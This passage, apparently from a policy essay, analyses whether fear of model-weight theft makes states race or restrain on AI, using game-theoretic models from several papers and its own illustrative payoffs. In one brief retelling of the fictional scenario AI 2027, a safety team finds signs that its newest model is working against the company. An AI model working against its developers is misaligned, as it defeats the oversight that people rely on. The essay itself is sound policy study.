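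All of these comparisons assume that the leader keeps advancing. If the leader stopped, an outsider that had relied on others' progress might stall too. ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. A theft on the day the members stopped development would bring the outsider level with them, but the outsider would then have nothing newer to steal.

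Suppose the members stop while China stays out, and Chinese companies have a sixteenth of the leaders' compute, growing as fast as the leaders' did before the stop. On the Institute for Progress's estimate, they would match the members' best model by their own efforts in about 13 months and pass it after that. (Distilling the members' existing models might cut this to about seven months.) If they stole that model on the first day, they would be level at once, but they still wouldn't have enough compute to train a better one from scratch until about month 13. On these assumptions, the theft brings parity forward by about a year but doesn't bring overtaking forward.

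The thief could continue training the stolen model instead of starting from scratch, and this later training now accounts for much of the industry's progress. American companies devote more than half their computing resources to techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, up from a twentieth in early 2024, the Hindustan Times reports. The thief could skip the earlier stages and put all its training compute into later training. It could also generate as much training data from its copy as its chips allowed, and read the full reasoning that American developers now hide from customers.

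The stolen model might do some of the outsider's research. Banerjee imagines a future unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. If ideas were all that held the outsider back, its 13 months would shrink to less than three. But testing ideas takes compute, and the outsider would have to run the stolen model, the experiments and the training on the same limited stock of chips. A model that speeds up research fivefold at a company with 16 times the outsider's compute would probably speed up the outsider's research a good deal less. Still, theft is most likely to lead to overtaking when the stolen model can do research, so governments that expect AI to automate research soon have more reason to worry about it.

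Countries other than China would find it much harder. According to an October 2025 analysis by the US Federal Reserve, cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute, China had 14 percent, and the rest of the world shared the remaining 12 percent. The ratio between the United States and China is about five to one here, far below 16, because the analysis compares whole countries and not just their top companies. If both countries signed, all the outsiders together would have roughly that 12 percent. At 3.25 months per doubling, an outsider with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would be about 22 months behind if it worked alone, close to the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect. The rate may well not hold over so wide a range.

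Members would also have some control over how fast an outsider could move after a theft. Even China depends on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, with much of that compute rented in other countries. If members caught an outsider with a stolen model, they could stop selling and renting chips to it. The chips it already had would keep working, so this would do more to stop it from getting ahead than to undo the theft.

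The table shows the likely result of a single theft of the members' best model.

| | Members are still advancing | Members have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a lot of compute, such as China | Parity or near-parity for a few months | Lasting parity, then a lead within about a year |
| Outsider with little compute | Little, since a free model will soon be as good | Near-parity: an equally good model, but few chips to run it on |

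Premise 2 is therefore strong if China is outside an agreement whose members have stopped. The estimate of "about a year" for that case assumes that the outsider's compute keeps growing, and a chip embargo could lengthen it considerably. If the United States and China are both members, a smaller country could still steal a dangerous model, which may be reason enough to fear it. But it would struggle to go beyond parity before the members noticed, unless the stolen model could do most of the research itself on very few chips.

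## Whether easy theft encourages racing or restraint

Even if a thief can catch up with the members of an agreement, the argument still needs premise 3, that a member would then be worse off than if it had refused to join. Writers on AI security disagree about whether easy theft encourages a state to race or to hold back. Some think a country with poorly guarded models can't risk being careful, because it could lose its lead at any moment. Others think such a country has less reason to race, because it couldn't keep any lead it gained.

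### The lead as time for safety

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that theft leaves no room for caution. His argument has four steps.

1. Making very powerful AI safe takes time.
2. A country can take that time only if it is ahead, because otherwise a rival will overtake it.
3. Theft removes the lead.
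4. The thief will not take time for safety either.

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would give a reasonable margin, since the leader could spend, say, an extra six months making sure its systems do what people intend. A lead of one or two months would leave no time for that. By this standard the United States already has little to spare, since most estimates of its lead over China are around seven to nine months. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that America's task was largely to avoid squandering its advantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the lead is 12 to 24 months in the better of the company's two scenarios for 2028, the same margin Aschenbrenner wanted.

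He most feared the theft of a model able to do AI research, just before such models began to speed up their own development. A thief that had been far behind could then automate its research too, and he thought China might well skip every safety precaution to win. (He didn't think the theft of GPT-4 would matter much.) He concluded that American companies need far better security, with the government's help. Someone could accept this whole argument and still want to sign an agreement to limit AI, particularly if the most likely thief signed too.

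*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, depicts a similar worry. Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal only one model from OpenBrain, an invented American company, before OpenBrain tightens its security, so China's leaders consider whether to act at once or wait for a better model. In February 2027 their spies steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain detects the theft, which "heightens the sense of an ongoing arms race". The US president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that receives the model, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

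Even after the theft, China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August and moving at half its pace, mainly because it has too few chips. But when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs in September that the newest model is working against the company, the two-month gap becomes a main argument against pausing, because managers fear a pause would give China the lead.

The story can't show what governments would do, but it does make clear how much of the argument concerns a country that slows down alone, which would be a worry even without theft. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who say China will jump ahead if America slows itself down are "absolutely correct". Fortune (2026) reports experts making the same point about companies, none of which can slow down alone without risking falling behind less cautious rivals. Theft makes slowing down alone more dangerous because it shortens the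 lead. If China had agreed to stop as well, OpenBrain would have needed a lead only over whoever stayed outside the agreement. In the story, China does want a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail because the US government prefers to try to widen its lead.

### Racing for something rivals can steal

The case that easy theft encourages restraint starts from what a state hopes to win.

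1. A state races in order to have AI that its rivals lack.
2. If rivals can steal the model, the winner has that advantage only briefly, and the loser doesn't go without for long.
3. A brief advantage is not enough to secure lasting dominance.

If this is right, theft narrows the difference between winning and losing, so states have less reason to race. Better security would then give them more reason to race, because it would make winning more valuable to the state that improved its security and losing worse for its rivals.

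Peter Jordan's *Hot Take*, a short note on securing AI companies, considers the two extremes of how easily models can be stolen. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or power, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate all the others, so they would all have a huge incentive to race. Jordan thinks the real world is somewhere in between. He is puzzled, though, that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, because his argument implies that nobody should be investing much in AGI while states can steal it.

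Theft by a foreign intelligence service probably does a company little commercial harm, since the thief is unlikely to compete for its customers. A government cares more about its military position relative to the thief, so theft should reduce its reward for racing more than it reduces a company's. But companies currently do most of the racing, so it might not slow much if governments lost interest.

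Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a more careful version of the argument. They argue that dominating everyone else may require a very large lead in capability, such as being at level 30 while competitors are at level 15. Competitors who can steal the leader's model, and are skilled enough to use and improve it, will not fall that far behind. The paper's table doesn't isolate the effect of theft, which was one of several reasons for lowering the payoff for racing alone.

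They leave the payoff for restraining alone at 0, although easy theft should raise it, because a state that held back could steal from the one that raced. If theft raised this payoff above 1, the value they give a mutual race, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. *AI 2027* hints that a state that has fallen behind could turn to theft instead of force. When China falls behind, the doves in its leadership suggest trying harder to steal another model, while the hawks urge action against Taiwan.

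Leads can also disappear without theft. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that lasts only months. The figure is less persuasive now that the American lead may be growing again, though a nine-month lead is still short.

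Much depends on step 3. Aschenbrenner believed that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage. If he was right, the winner might use its advantage before anyone stole the model, and the prize would be almost as large as with perfect security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance in capability would be enough. No precedent settles this, so governments will mostly have to guess.

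Both sides could still be right, because the two effects come at different times. The expectation of theft makes racing less valuable to a government that is still deciding whether to race or sign. Once a theft has happened, the victim has lost its lead and feels pressure to go faster, as the White House does in *AI 2027*. Governments should consider both effects when deciding whether to sign.

### Counting theft on both sides

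The condition for joining used earlier, p(1 − q)a ≥ b, counts theft only against joining. To correct this, let L be what theft costs a state that races. The state then joins if

p(1 − q)a ≥ b − qL.

This correction and the numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a published model. For simplicity, the correction uses the same q for both choices. In the earlier example with a = 4, b = 2, p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, and with failed restraint worth 0, joining was worth 1.6 and racing 2, so the state refused. If L = 1, racing is worth 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, slightly less than joining, so the state joins. It now starts refusing when q reaches about 0.55, instead of 0.375.

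A small increase in q, the chance of theft, lowers the value of joining by pa times the increase and the value of racing by L times the increase. A higher chance of theft therefore discourages joining only when pa exceeds L. In the example, pa is 3.2 and L is 1, so theft still discourages joining, but less than it seemed to under the assumption that theft doesn't affect racing.

If theft is certain, joining is worth 0 and racing is worth b − L, so in this notation premise 3 is the claim that L is less than b. That is true in the example, where L is 1 and b is 2, but the state still joins because the chance of theft is only one half. For premise 3 to keep a state out, theft also has to be likely enough. If L equals b, theft reduces the value of either choice to 0, so joining is better whenever pa is greater than b, at any q below 1.

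Theft may be more likely under a pause than during a race. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to find out what it could do, because Anthropic had not made it available for others to test. A pause that kept the best models private would create more targets like this. It would also give spies years to steal the same model, since no newer one would replace it, and a thief that expected only one chance would have no reason to wait for a better model.

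However, a pause would make strict security easier to accept. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that protecting models from states will greatly slow safety and capabilities research. Developers that have agreed to stop advancing capabilities would lose less from this slowdown, although their safety research would still suffer.

The state's choice in the example is sensitive to this difference. If q stays at 0.5 for a state that races but is 0.6 for one that joins, joining is worth 0.8 × 0.4 × 4 = 1.28 and the state refuses. If q is instead 0.4 for a state that joins, joining is worth 1.92 and the state joins. The choice changes when q for a joining state is about 0.53, and nobody can estimate the chance of theft that precisely.

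Theft may also do more harm under a pause than in a race. The example partly assumes this, since theft reduces the expected value of joining from 3.2 to 0 but the value of racing only from 2 to 1. If the thief overtook a member for good, leaving it at −0.5 instead of 0, joining would be worth 1.35 and the state would refuse. A right to resume training after a theft would make joining more attractive.

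### Who the thief is

L depends on what the thief does with the model. A cautious thief would test the model carefully and take its time before building a better one. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that once China has models with dangerous capabilities, it will face incentives very similar to America's. But *StanislavKrym's Shortform* notes that China races on in both endings of *AI 2027* because it can't risk falling further behind. In that scenario, the thief is chasing a victim that is still ahead, whereas a thief that had caught up with members who had stopped would have more room to be careful.

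Aschenbrenner's fourth step fails if the thief is cautious, and theft then does less harm whether or not the victim has joined the agreement. Suppose theft by a cautious thief leaves a member with a payoff of 1 and lowers a racing state's payoff by 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, joining is worth 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.1 and racing is worth 1.75, so the state joins more readily than before.

A terrorist group has no interest in parity and couldn't train a frontier model further. The harm it could do with a stolen model depends on how capable the model is, and a lead over China does little to prevent that harm. In *AI 2027*, the American government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights of the model Agent-3-mini would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

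Racing produces such models sooner, so the fear that terrorists will steal them is a reason for restraint. Suppose that the models a cap allows are too weak for terrorists to do much with, and that the state distrusts its partner, so that p = 0.4. Without theft, joining is worth 1.6 and racing is worth 2, so the state refuses to join. A 20 percent chance of a theft that would lower a racing state's payoff by 3 reduces the value of racing to 1.4, and the state joins. The fear favors joining only if the cap takes effect before the dangerous model is built. If terrorists can steal one that already exists, the danger is the same for members and non-members and shouldn't affect the choice. Jordan, who left misuse out of his main argument, accepts that misuse makes the case for security much stronger.

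A reckless state with few chips is a similar case, because it depends on what it can steal, and members that have stopped developing AI have no newer models for it to take. A reckless state with many chips is much more dangerous to an agreement, because it can develop a stolen model further by itself, without precautions, while the members do no development of their own. If they had been racing, they might have stayed ahead of it.

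Premise 3 is most plausible here, but it still isn't certain. A two-month lead over a careless rival doesn't protect anyone if the rival loses control of what it builds, and racing adds the danger that the leader loses control first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless, partly because human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary. A government that feared domination more would have good reason to accept premise 3.

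China would be the outsider that best fits this description if it stayed out and turned out to be reckless. The AI Futures Project, which cast China as the thief in *AI 2027*, has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as a recommendation. In the plan, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This depends on a joint regulatory regime that includes China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

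## What formal models of AI races imply

The illustrative numbers so far were for one state's decision, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have also built models of AI races in which every side chooses its best reply to the others. None of the seven models discussed below includes theft, so any result here that involves theft is an inference from the models' equations, not one of the papers' findings.

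### What rivals know about each other

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

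They then vary what the teams know. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- nobody knows any team's capability, even their own: 0 percent
- each team knows only its own: 33 percent
- everybody knows everybody's: 42 percent

If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a disaster requires every team to be weak. If all teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams that are closely matched will both take risks. But knowing rivals' capabilities doesn't always make disaster more likely. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is about 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

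Spies in this model can steal only information, but the model can be extended to let them steal capability too. When everything is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a rival steals enough capability to catch up before the teams choose their safety levels, the lead and the safety level both fall to 0, and disaster is certain. The finding that information raises risk still holds, and theft raises the risk further. The calculation probably overstates the danger from stolen weights, because capability in the model means the ability to build AI, and weights provide only part of that.

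Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this structure but let luck play a part. Two states choose their safety levels, the payoffs are the same, and state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level (and e is now the usual mathematical constant). They call m decisiveness. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when m = 1 and 98 percent of the time when m = 20. Armstrong and colleagues studied the extreme case in which the better performer always wins.

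Adding luck to the models changes their result about information. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and sacrifice safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the first, calming effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. An example of the calming effect is Einstein's remark, which they quote, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

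Learning that there is a wide gap between them can reassure both states, but theft removes most of this effect by closing the gap. If both know about the theft, they can learn only that they are close. The finding that openness usually lowers risk is therefore unlikely to hold where theft is easy. But if the victim doesn't notice the theft, it still believes it is ahead and has no new reason to cut corners.

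Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety, relative to the winner. This result still holds when models can be stolen, and it probably matters more, because a thief that loses the race can still run a powerful model, carefully or not. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds that the country behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or that country is not very capable. By helping such a country catch up, theft could lead it to use the technology.

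### A prize that the loser can take

These states cannot decide together to slow down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models something closer to that choice for two countries. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A and the other receives B, but if either has accelerated, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half.

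Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is therefore worth doing if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, as in a stag hunt, there are two stable outcomes: both countries go slowly, or both accelerate. A country always does better to accelerate if its rival does, since it will incur c either way.

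Let A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1.5. Accelerating gains 0.25 × 8 = 2, which exceeds 1.5, so both countries accelerate. Now suppose the loser has a one-half chance of stealing the winner's AGI, after which each country gets 6. On average the winner then gets 8 and the loser 4. Accelerating now gains only 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so mutual restraint becomes stable. In general, if theft happens with probability q and leaves the two countries equal, it multiplies the prize A − B by 1 − q. This is a formal version of the earlier argument that easy theft discourages racing. Abraham and colleagues list a second-mover advantage among the extensions that could change their game, and theft is one source of such an advantage.

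An outsider has the opposite effect. Suppose that with probability q a third country steals from the other two and accelerates, whatever pace they have chosen. Restraint then avoids the cost c only with probability 1 − q, and it is stable only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < (1 − q)c.

If c = 2.5, restraint is stable without an outsider, because 2 is less than 2.5. At q = 0.25 the right-hand side falls to about 1.9, so both countries accelerate. This ignores the chance that the outsider builds AGI first, which would also lower the prize. The RAND result still holds, in that the outcome depends on the size of the prize and the danger, but theft can affect either one, depending on who the thief is.

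In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries get smaller benefits from ordinary AI while they wait. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is likely to take many rounds and when a slower pace brings larger benefits in the meantime. Countries can also enforce restraint by threatening to accelerate forever if their partner accelerates. This threat works against a partner with something to lose but does little to deter an outsider that was never holding back.

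### What happens when the gap closes

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is about a moratorium on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every economically relevant field. In its model, a leader and a laggard each choose whether to pause or race. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. C can be greater than 1, so the loss from a catastrophe can be larger than the gain from winning.

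The paper calculates how large C must be before each state pauses. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1 in the paper), its formulas reduce to two conditions. Let ℓ be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice.

- It pauses alongside a pausing rival if C ≥ 5.18ℓ − 1.
- It pauses even though its rival races if C ≥ 19.7ℓ − 1.

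A leader with a capability lead of 0.2 has a 12 percent chance of losing, and the laggard has an 88 percent chance. If the laggard catches up through theft, each has a 50 percent chance. The table gives the smallest C at which each state pauses.

| | With a lead of 0.2 | After a theft that brings parity |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | any C | 1.6 |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 1.4 | 8.9 |
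| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 16.4 | 8.9 |

The effect of the theft depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be (C). At C = 5, before the theft, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard follows, so a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. After the theft, a mutual pause is still stable, but so is a mutual race, and each state has to trust the other to pause. At C = 2, before the theft, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The theft makes a mutual pause possible, because a laggard that has caught up has less to gain from taking risks to move faster. At C = 1.5, the leader also pauses alone before the theft, but both states race after it.

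The main result of Roussel and colleagues is that a moratorium serves a state's own interest if the state fears catastrophe enough. This still holds after a theft, though a theft can turn a secure pause into a fragile one. If the loser can copy the superintelligence after the race, the winner's advantage also shrinks. Halving that advantage lowers the C needed for a mutual pause at parity from 1.6 to 0.3.

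Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would shrink the room for a moratorium, and an outsider is an extra player. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump took the position he set out in Shenzhen.

### Publishing a model as a stand-in for theft

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives its rivals what they could otherwise get by stealing them. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, study when a developer would choose to publish. The players can be companies or countries, and each has a position in the race. A player that publishes its model raises its own position by δ, because outside researchers find bugs, suggest improvements and become easier to recruit. It also raises each rival's position by an amount that depends on the rival. A player's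 payoff is its own position minus that of its best-placed rival.

A player therefore publishes if δ is larger than the rise in its best rival's position. Players at the back of the race have more reason to publish, since their models hardly help the leaders.

A theft resembles a publication that reaches only one reader and brings the developer no benefit. Suppose the leader is at 10, the runner-up at 8 and an outsider at 3. If stolen weights move the outsider up by 4, to 7, the leader's advantage over its closest rival stays at 2, because that rival is still the runner-up. If they move the outsider up by 7, to 10, the advantage falls to 0. By this measure, a leader has little to fear from a thief that can't make full use of the weights.

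Theft may also change who publishes. If the leader's best rival already has the weights, publishing them gives that rival little more, while the leader still gains δ. A developer that discovered a theft might therefore release the model, provided no other rival would gain too much. Every other outsider would then get it free. The possibility of theft thus weakens the result that players far behind have the most reason to publish.

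Mladenovic and colleagues' game includes neither disasters nor limits on development, and it counts more scientific progress as a social good. It is therefore more useful for working out how much a developer loses from a leak than for deciding whether a state should join an agreement. They also prove that it is NP-hard to find out whether any stable outcome exists other than everybody staying closed. This means no known method solves every large case quickly, though that hardly matters with a handful of states.

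### Cheating on an agreement that already exists

Aarne and Petrie start with two powers that have already agreed to limits. Each can keep to the limits or cheat in secret, and once either discovers the other cheating, both race. The agreement holds if W(1 − d)s < 1, where W is the value of winning, d is the risk of catastrophe, s is the chance of winning for whoever cheats first, and 1 is the value of continued cooperation.

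If an outsider steals a model and overtakes both powers with probability q, leaving them with nothing, cooperation is worth only 1 − q. The condition becomes

W(1 − d)s < 1 − q.

Aarne and Petrie think that fast verification would keep s fairly close to 0.5. At s = 0.5, with their values of W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.675, so the agreement holds as long as q is below about a third. But a cheat's winnings can also be stolen. If theft reduces them by the same proportion, the factor 1 − q appears on both sides and cancels, so their stability result still holds. It fails only if theft hurts a cooperating state sufficiently more than a cheat.

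Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of enforcing limits through special chips. Some chips would only report what their owners do, while others would block forbidden training. Chips that block training are better at preventing cheating, but a state that found a way round them might build a large lead while its rivals were still bound. An outsider with a stolen model and ordinary chips would be in much the same position. Members of the agreement might be unable to resume training until the states in charge of the rules had approved a change. Aarne and Petrie list extracting a powerful model as a possible aim of attackers and note that it might require compromising only one device, but their stability model doesn't include this threat.

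### Pacing a dangerous frontier

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two self-interested companies would slow AI to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

At every moment, company i chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability Aᵢ is the total of its past speeds. Safety research and institutions separately raise the level of capability the world can handle, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The frontier is the leading company's capability, and D is how far the frontier is above this level.

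The hazard λ(D) is the chance of disaster per unit of time. It is zero while the frontier is on or below the safety line. It can jump to a positive level as soon as the frontier crosses the line, and it never falls as the distance D above the line grows. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because models that are already too capable remain dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good.

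Until then, company i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α > β > 0,

where j is its rival. A company's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both gain when they advance together. With α = 2 and β = 1, an advance of 0.1 raises a company's profit by 22 percent if it advances alone and by 11 percent if its rival advances equally. The companies discount later profits at a rate r.

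Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both companies go at full speed forever. In pacing, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race for a time and then wait for its rival. Companies that are level and on the safety line advance at speed g, so that they never cross it. (If the frontier is already too far above the line, waiting costs too much and even this pattern leads to racing.)

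The effective hazard summarises the danger in a single number. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line as valuable as it actually is, and it determines which pattern is an equilibrium, or stable outcome.

| Effective hazard | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Between the two cutoffs | Above (1 − g)α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Only racing | Racing and pacing | Only pacing |

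When both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this lower cutoff, both prefer a shared race because the extra growth is worth the danger. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival always races. Slowing down to the safety line reduces this leader's growth rate by (1 − g)α, and when the hazard is above the cutoff, the added safety is worth the lost growth. Between the two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, much as in a stag hunt.

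In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so the example falls in the middle region. The leader is on the safety line and 0.1 ahead. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit rate by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The leader therefore races, although both companies would do better if both paced.

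Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, but they note that pacing is easier to sustain if the players also care about harm to society. A government might therefore be more willing to pace than a company would.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each company hide its progress for a time L before releasing a model. A company that starts racing in secret can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. At low hazards, pacing is impossible even without this delay. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay. In between, if the hazard never rises above that cutoff, pacing survives only when L is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum L of about 0.61, which is long enough to build a secret lead of 0.3. They suggest that an independent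 evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay.

#### If the follower steals the leader's model

Suppose the follower steals the leader's model and jumps to its level. The hazard doesn't change, because it depends on the frontier, which is still the leader's original capability. But the leader's profit rate falls because its rival is now more capable. If the lead was G, the leader's profit rate is multiplied by e^(−βG). In the example, with β = 1 and G = 0.1, it falls by 9.5 percent.

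The leader's total loss from the theft depends on how long its lead would otherwise have lasted. If both companies race at full speed, the leader would have kept its lead forever, so it loses 9.5 percent of all its future profits. If the leader paces, the follower would have caught up anyway after G/(1 − g) = 0.2 units of time, so the leader loses only what was left of a lead it had already decided to give up. Under an agreement that freezes both countries' positions, a pausing leader would have kept its lead, so it loses 9.5 percent, as a racing leader does.

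The table gives the leader's total payoff per unit of its initial profit rate.

| | No theft | Theft at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.312 |
| Leader paces while the follower catches up, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.362 |
| Both pace and an agreement freezes the lead | 0.400 | 0.362 |
| Leader had been pacing, but the theft makes both race | – | 0.312 |

Theft lowers the payoff of a leader that paces while its rival catches up by about 0.008, a quarter of the 0.033 that a racing leader loses. A pacing leader with a frozen lead loses 0.038, slightly more than the racing leader, but its payoff after the theft is still 0.362, which is more than a racing leader gets without any theft. A pacing leader would be hurt most if the theft destroyed trust and both companies started to race, which would reduce its payoff to 0.312.

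The three regions still apply after this kind of theft because their cutoffs don't depend on the size of the lead. Two companies that are level on the safety line can still pace if the effective hazard is above 0.5. In the middle region, though, they can also race, and a theft might make each expect the other to do so.

Expecting theft could even encourage restraint. If a rival copies every advance at once but makes none itself, the leader's profit is exp((α − β)A), and the leader gains from racing forever only if the hazard is below the lower cutoff. At a hazard of 0.9, the leader would pace without needing to trust anyone, because only the leader can advance the frontier.

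#### If the thief then races

A thief with its own researchers and chips is more dangerous. Suppose it catches up and then races at full speed whatever the victim does. The frontier then moves at full speed even if the victim slows down, so slowing down reduces the victim's profit without making it any safer. The victim therefore races at every level of hazard, including those where pacing was previously the only equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh's result for high hazards thus fails if the thief is committed to racing, but it still holds if the thief is self-interested and fears disaster as much as the victim does, since the thief then has the same reason to pace once it has caught up.

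The speed of an outsider that steals a model also matters. Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same maximum speed, but an outsider with few chips would be slower. If its maximum speed v is less than g, the speed of safety research, it may hold the most advanced model while the members pause, but that model's distance above the safety line keeps shrinking. If v is greater than g, the distance grows, and the members' restraint can't prevent that. The danger of disaster therefore depends more on the outsider's speed relative to safety research than on whether it has passed the members, although a government worried about military power would care about both.

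The result about hidden progress also holds, though spying affects it in two ways. A member with good spies learns sooner that its partner is cheating, and the shorter delay helps sustain pacing. But an outsider that steals a model and keeps quiet starts its hidden development at the frontier, so it could be ahead of everybody by the time anyone notices.

### A model with both an agreement and a thief

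None of these seven models includes both an agreement to limit AI and an outsider able to steal, though others may. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model in which a lagging country promises not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If technological supremacy is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only when the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. Theft could disrupt the pact by changing that gap, or by giving the lagging country the discoveries it was supposed to receive in exchange for its promise.

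A formal model that tested the whole argument about theft would need at least three players, two of them possible members of an agreement and the third an outsider that can join, steal or do neither. The outsider should be able to steal whether or not the others have signed. The chance of theft should depend on how many places hold the AI model and how well the least secure of them guards it. How fast the outsider advances after a theft should depend on the chips it has. Members would need some chance of noticing the theft and a rule about whether they may then resume training.

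A small extension of Fudenberg and Koh's example shows what the answer would turn on. Two members are level on the safety line, the hazard above it is a constant 0.9, and a theft arrives at rate h per unit of time. After the theft everybody races. Without an outsider, racing would be worth R = 0.345 to a member, but the thief's competition leaves it with only a share of that: k₁ if the members had been pacing and k₂ if they had been racing. Joint pacing and joint racing are then worth

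- pacing: (1 + h·k₁·R) / (2.5 + h)
- racing: (1 + h·k₂·R) / (2.9 + h)

The 2.5 and 2.9 are the rates at which the two streams of profit lose value through discounting and hazard, after allowing for growth.

If k₁ and k₂ are equal, pacing is worth more than racing however likely theft is, because members earn safe profits until the theft and are no worse off afterwards than if they had raced all along. Premise 3 can hold only if k₁ is lower than k₂, perhaps because members that had been pacing lack the staff or newer models they need to respond. Suppose theft arrives at rate 1 and racing members keep 90 percent of R. Racing is then the better choice only if pacing members keep less than about 51 percent. At rate 10, when theft is almost immediate, that threshold rises to about 86 percent.

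These numbers depend on a hazard that nobody has measured, and a government that estimated it at below 0.5 would prefer to race even if there were no risk of theft. For a government that takes the danger seriously, the difference between k₁ and k₂ matters as much as the chance of theft. Members could narrow that difference by detecting thefts quickly, keeping their research teams together during a pause and agreeing in advance when training may resume.

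## The reasons governments give

Governments don't publish how they weigh racing against restraint, so the reasons they give in speeches, memos and answers to reporters are the closest thing to a direct test of premise 4, the claim that fear of theft decides whether states join an agreement. The test is weak because officials have so far reacted only to company leaders who want a slowdown, declarations without legal force and each other's trade measures.

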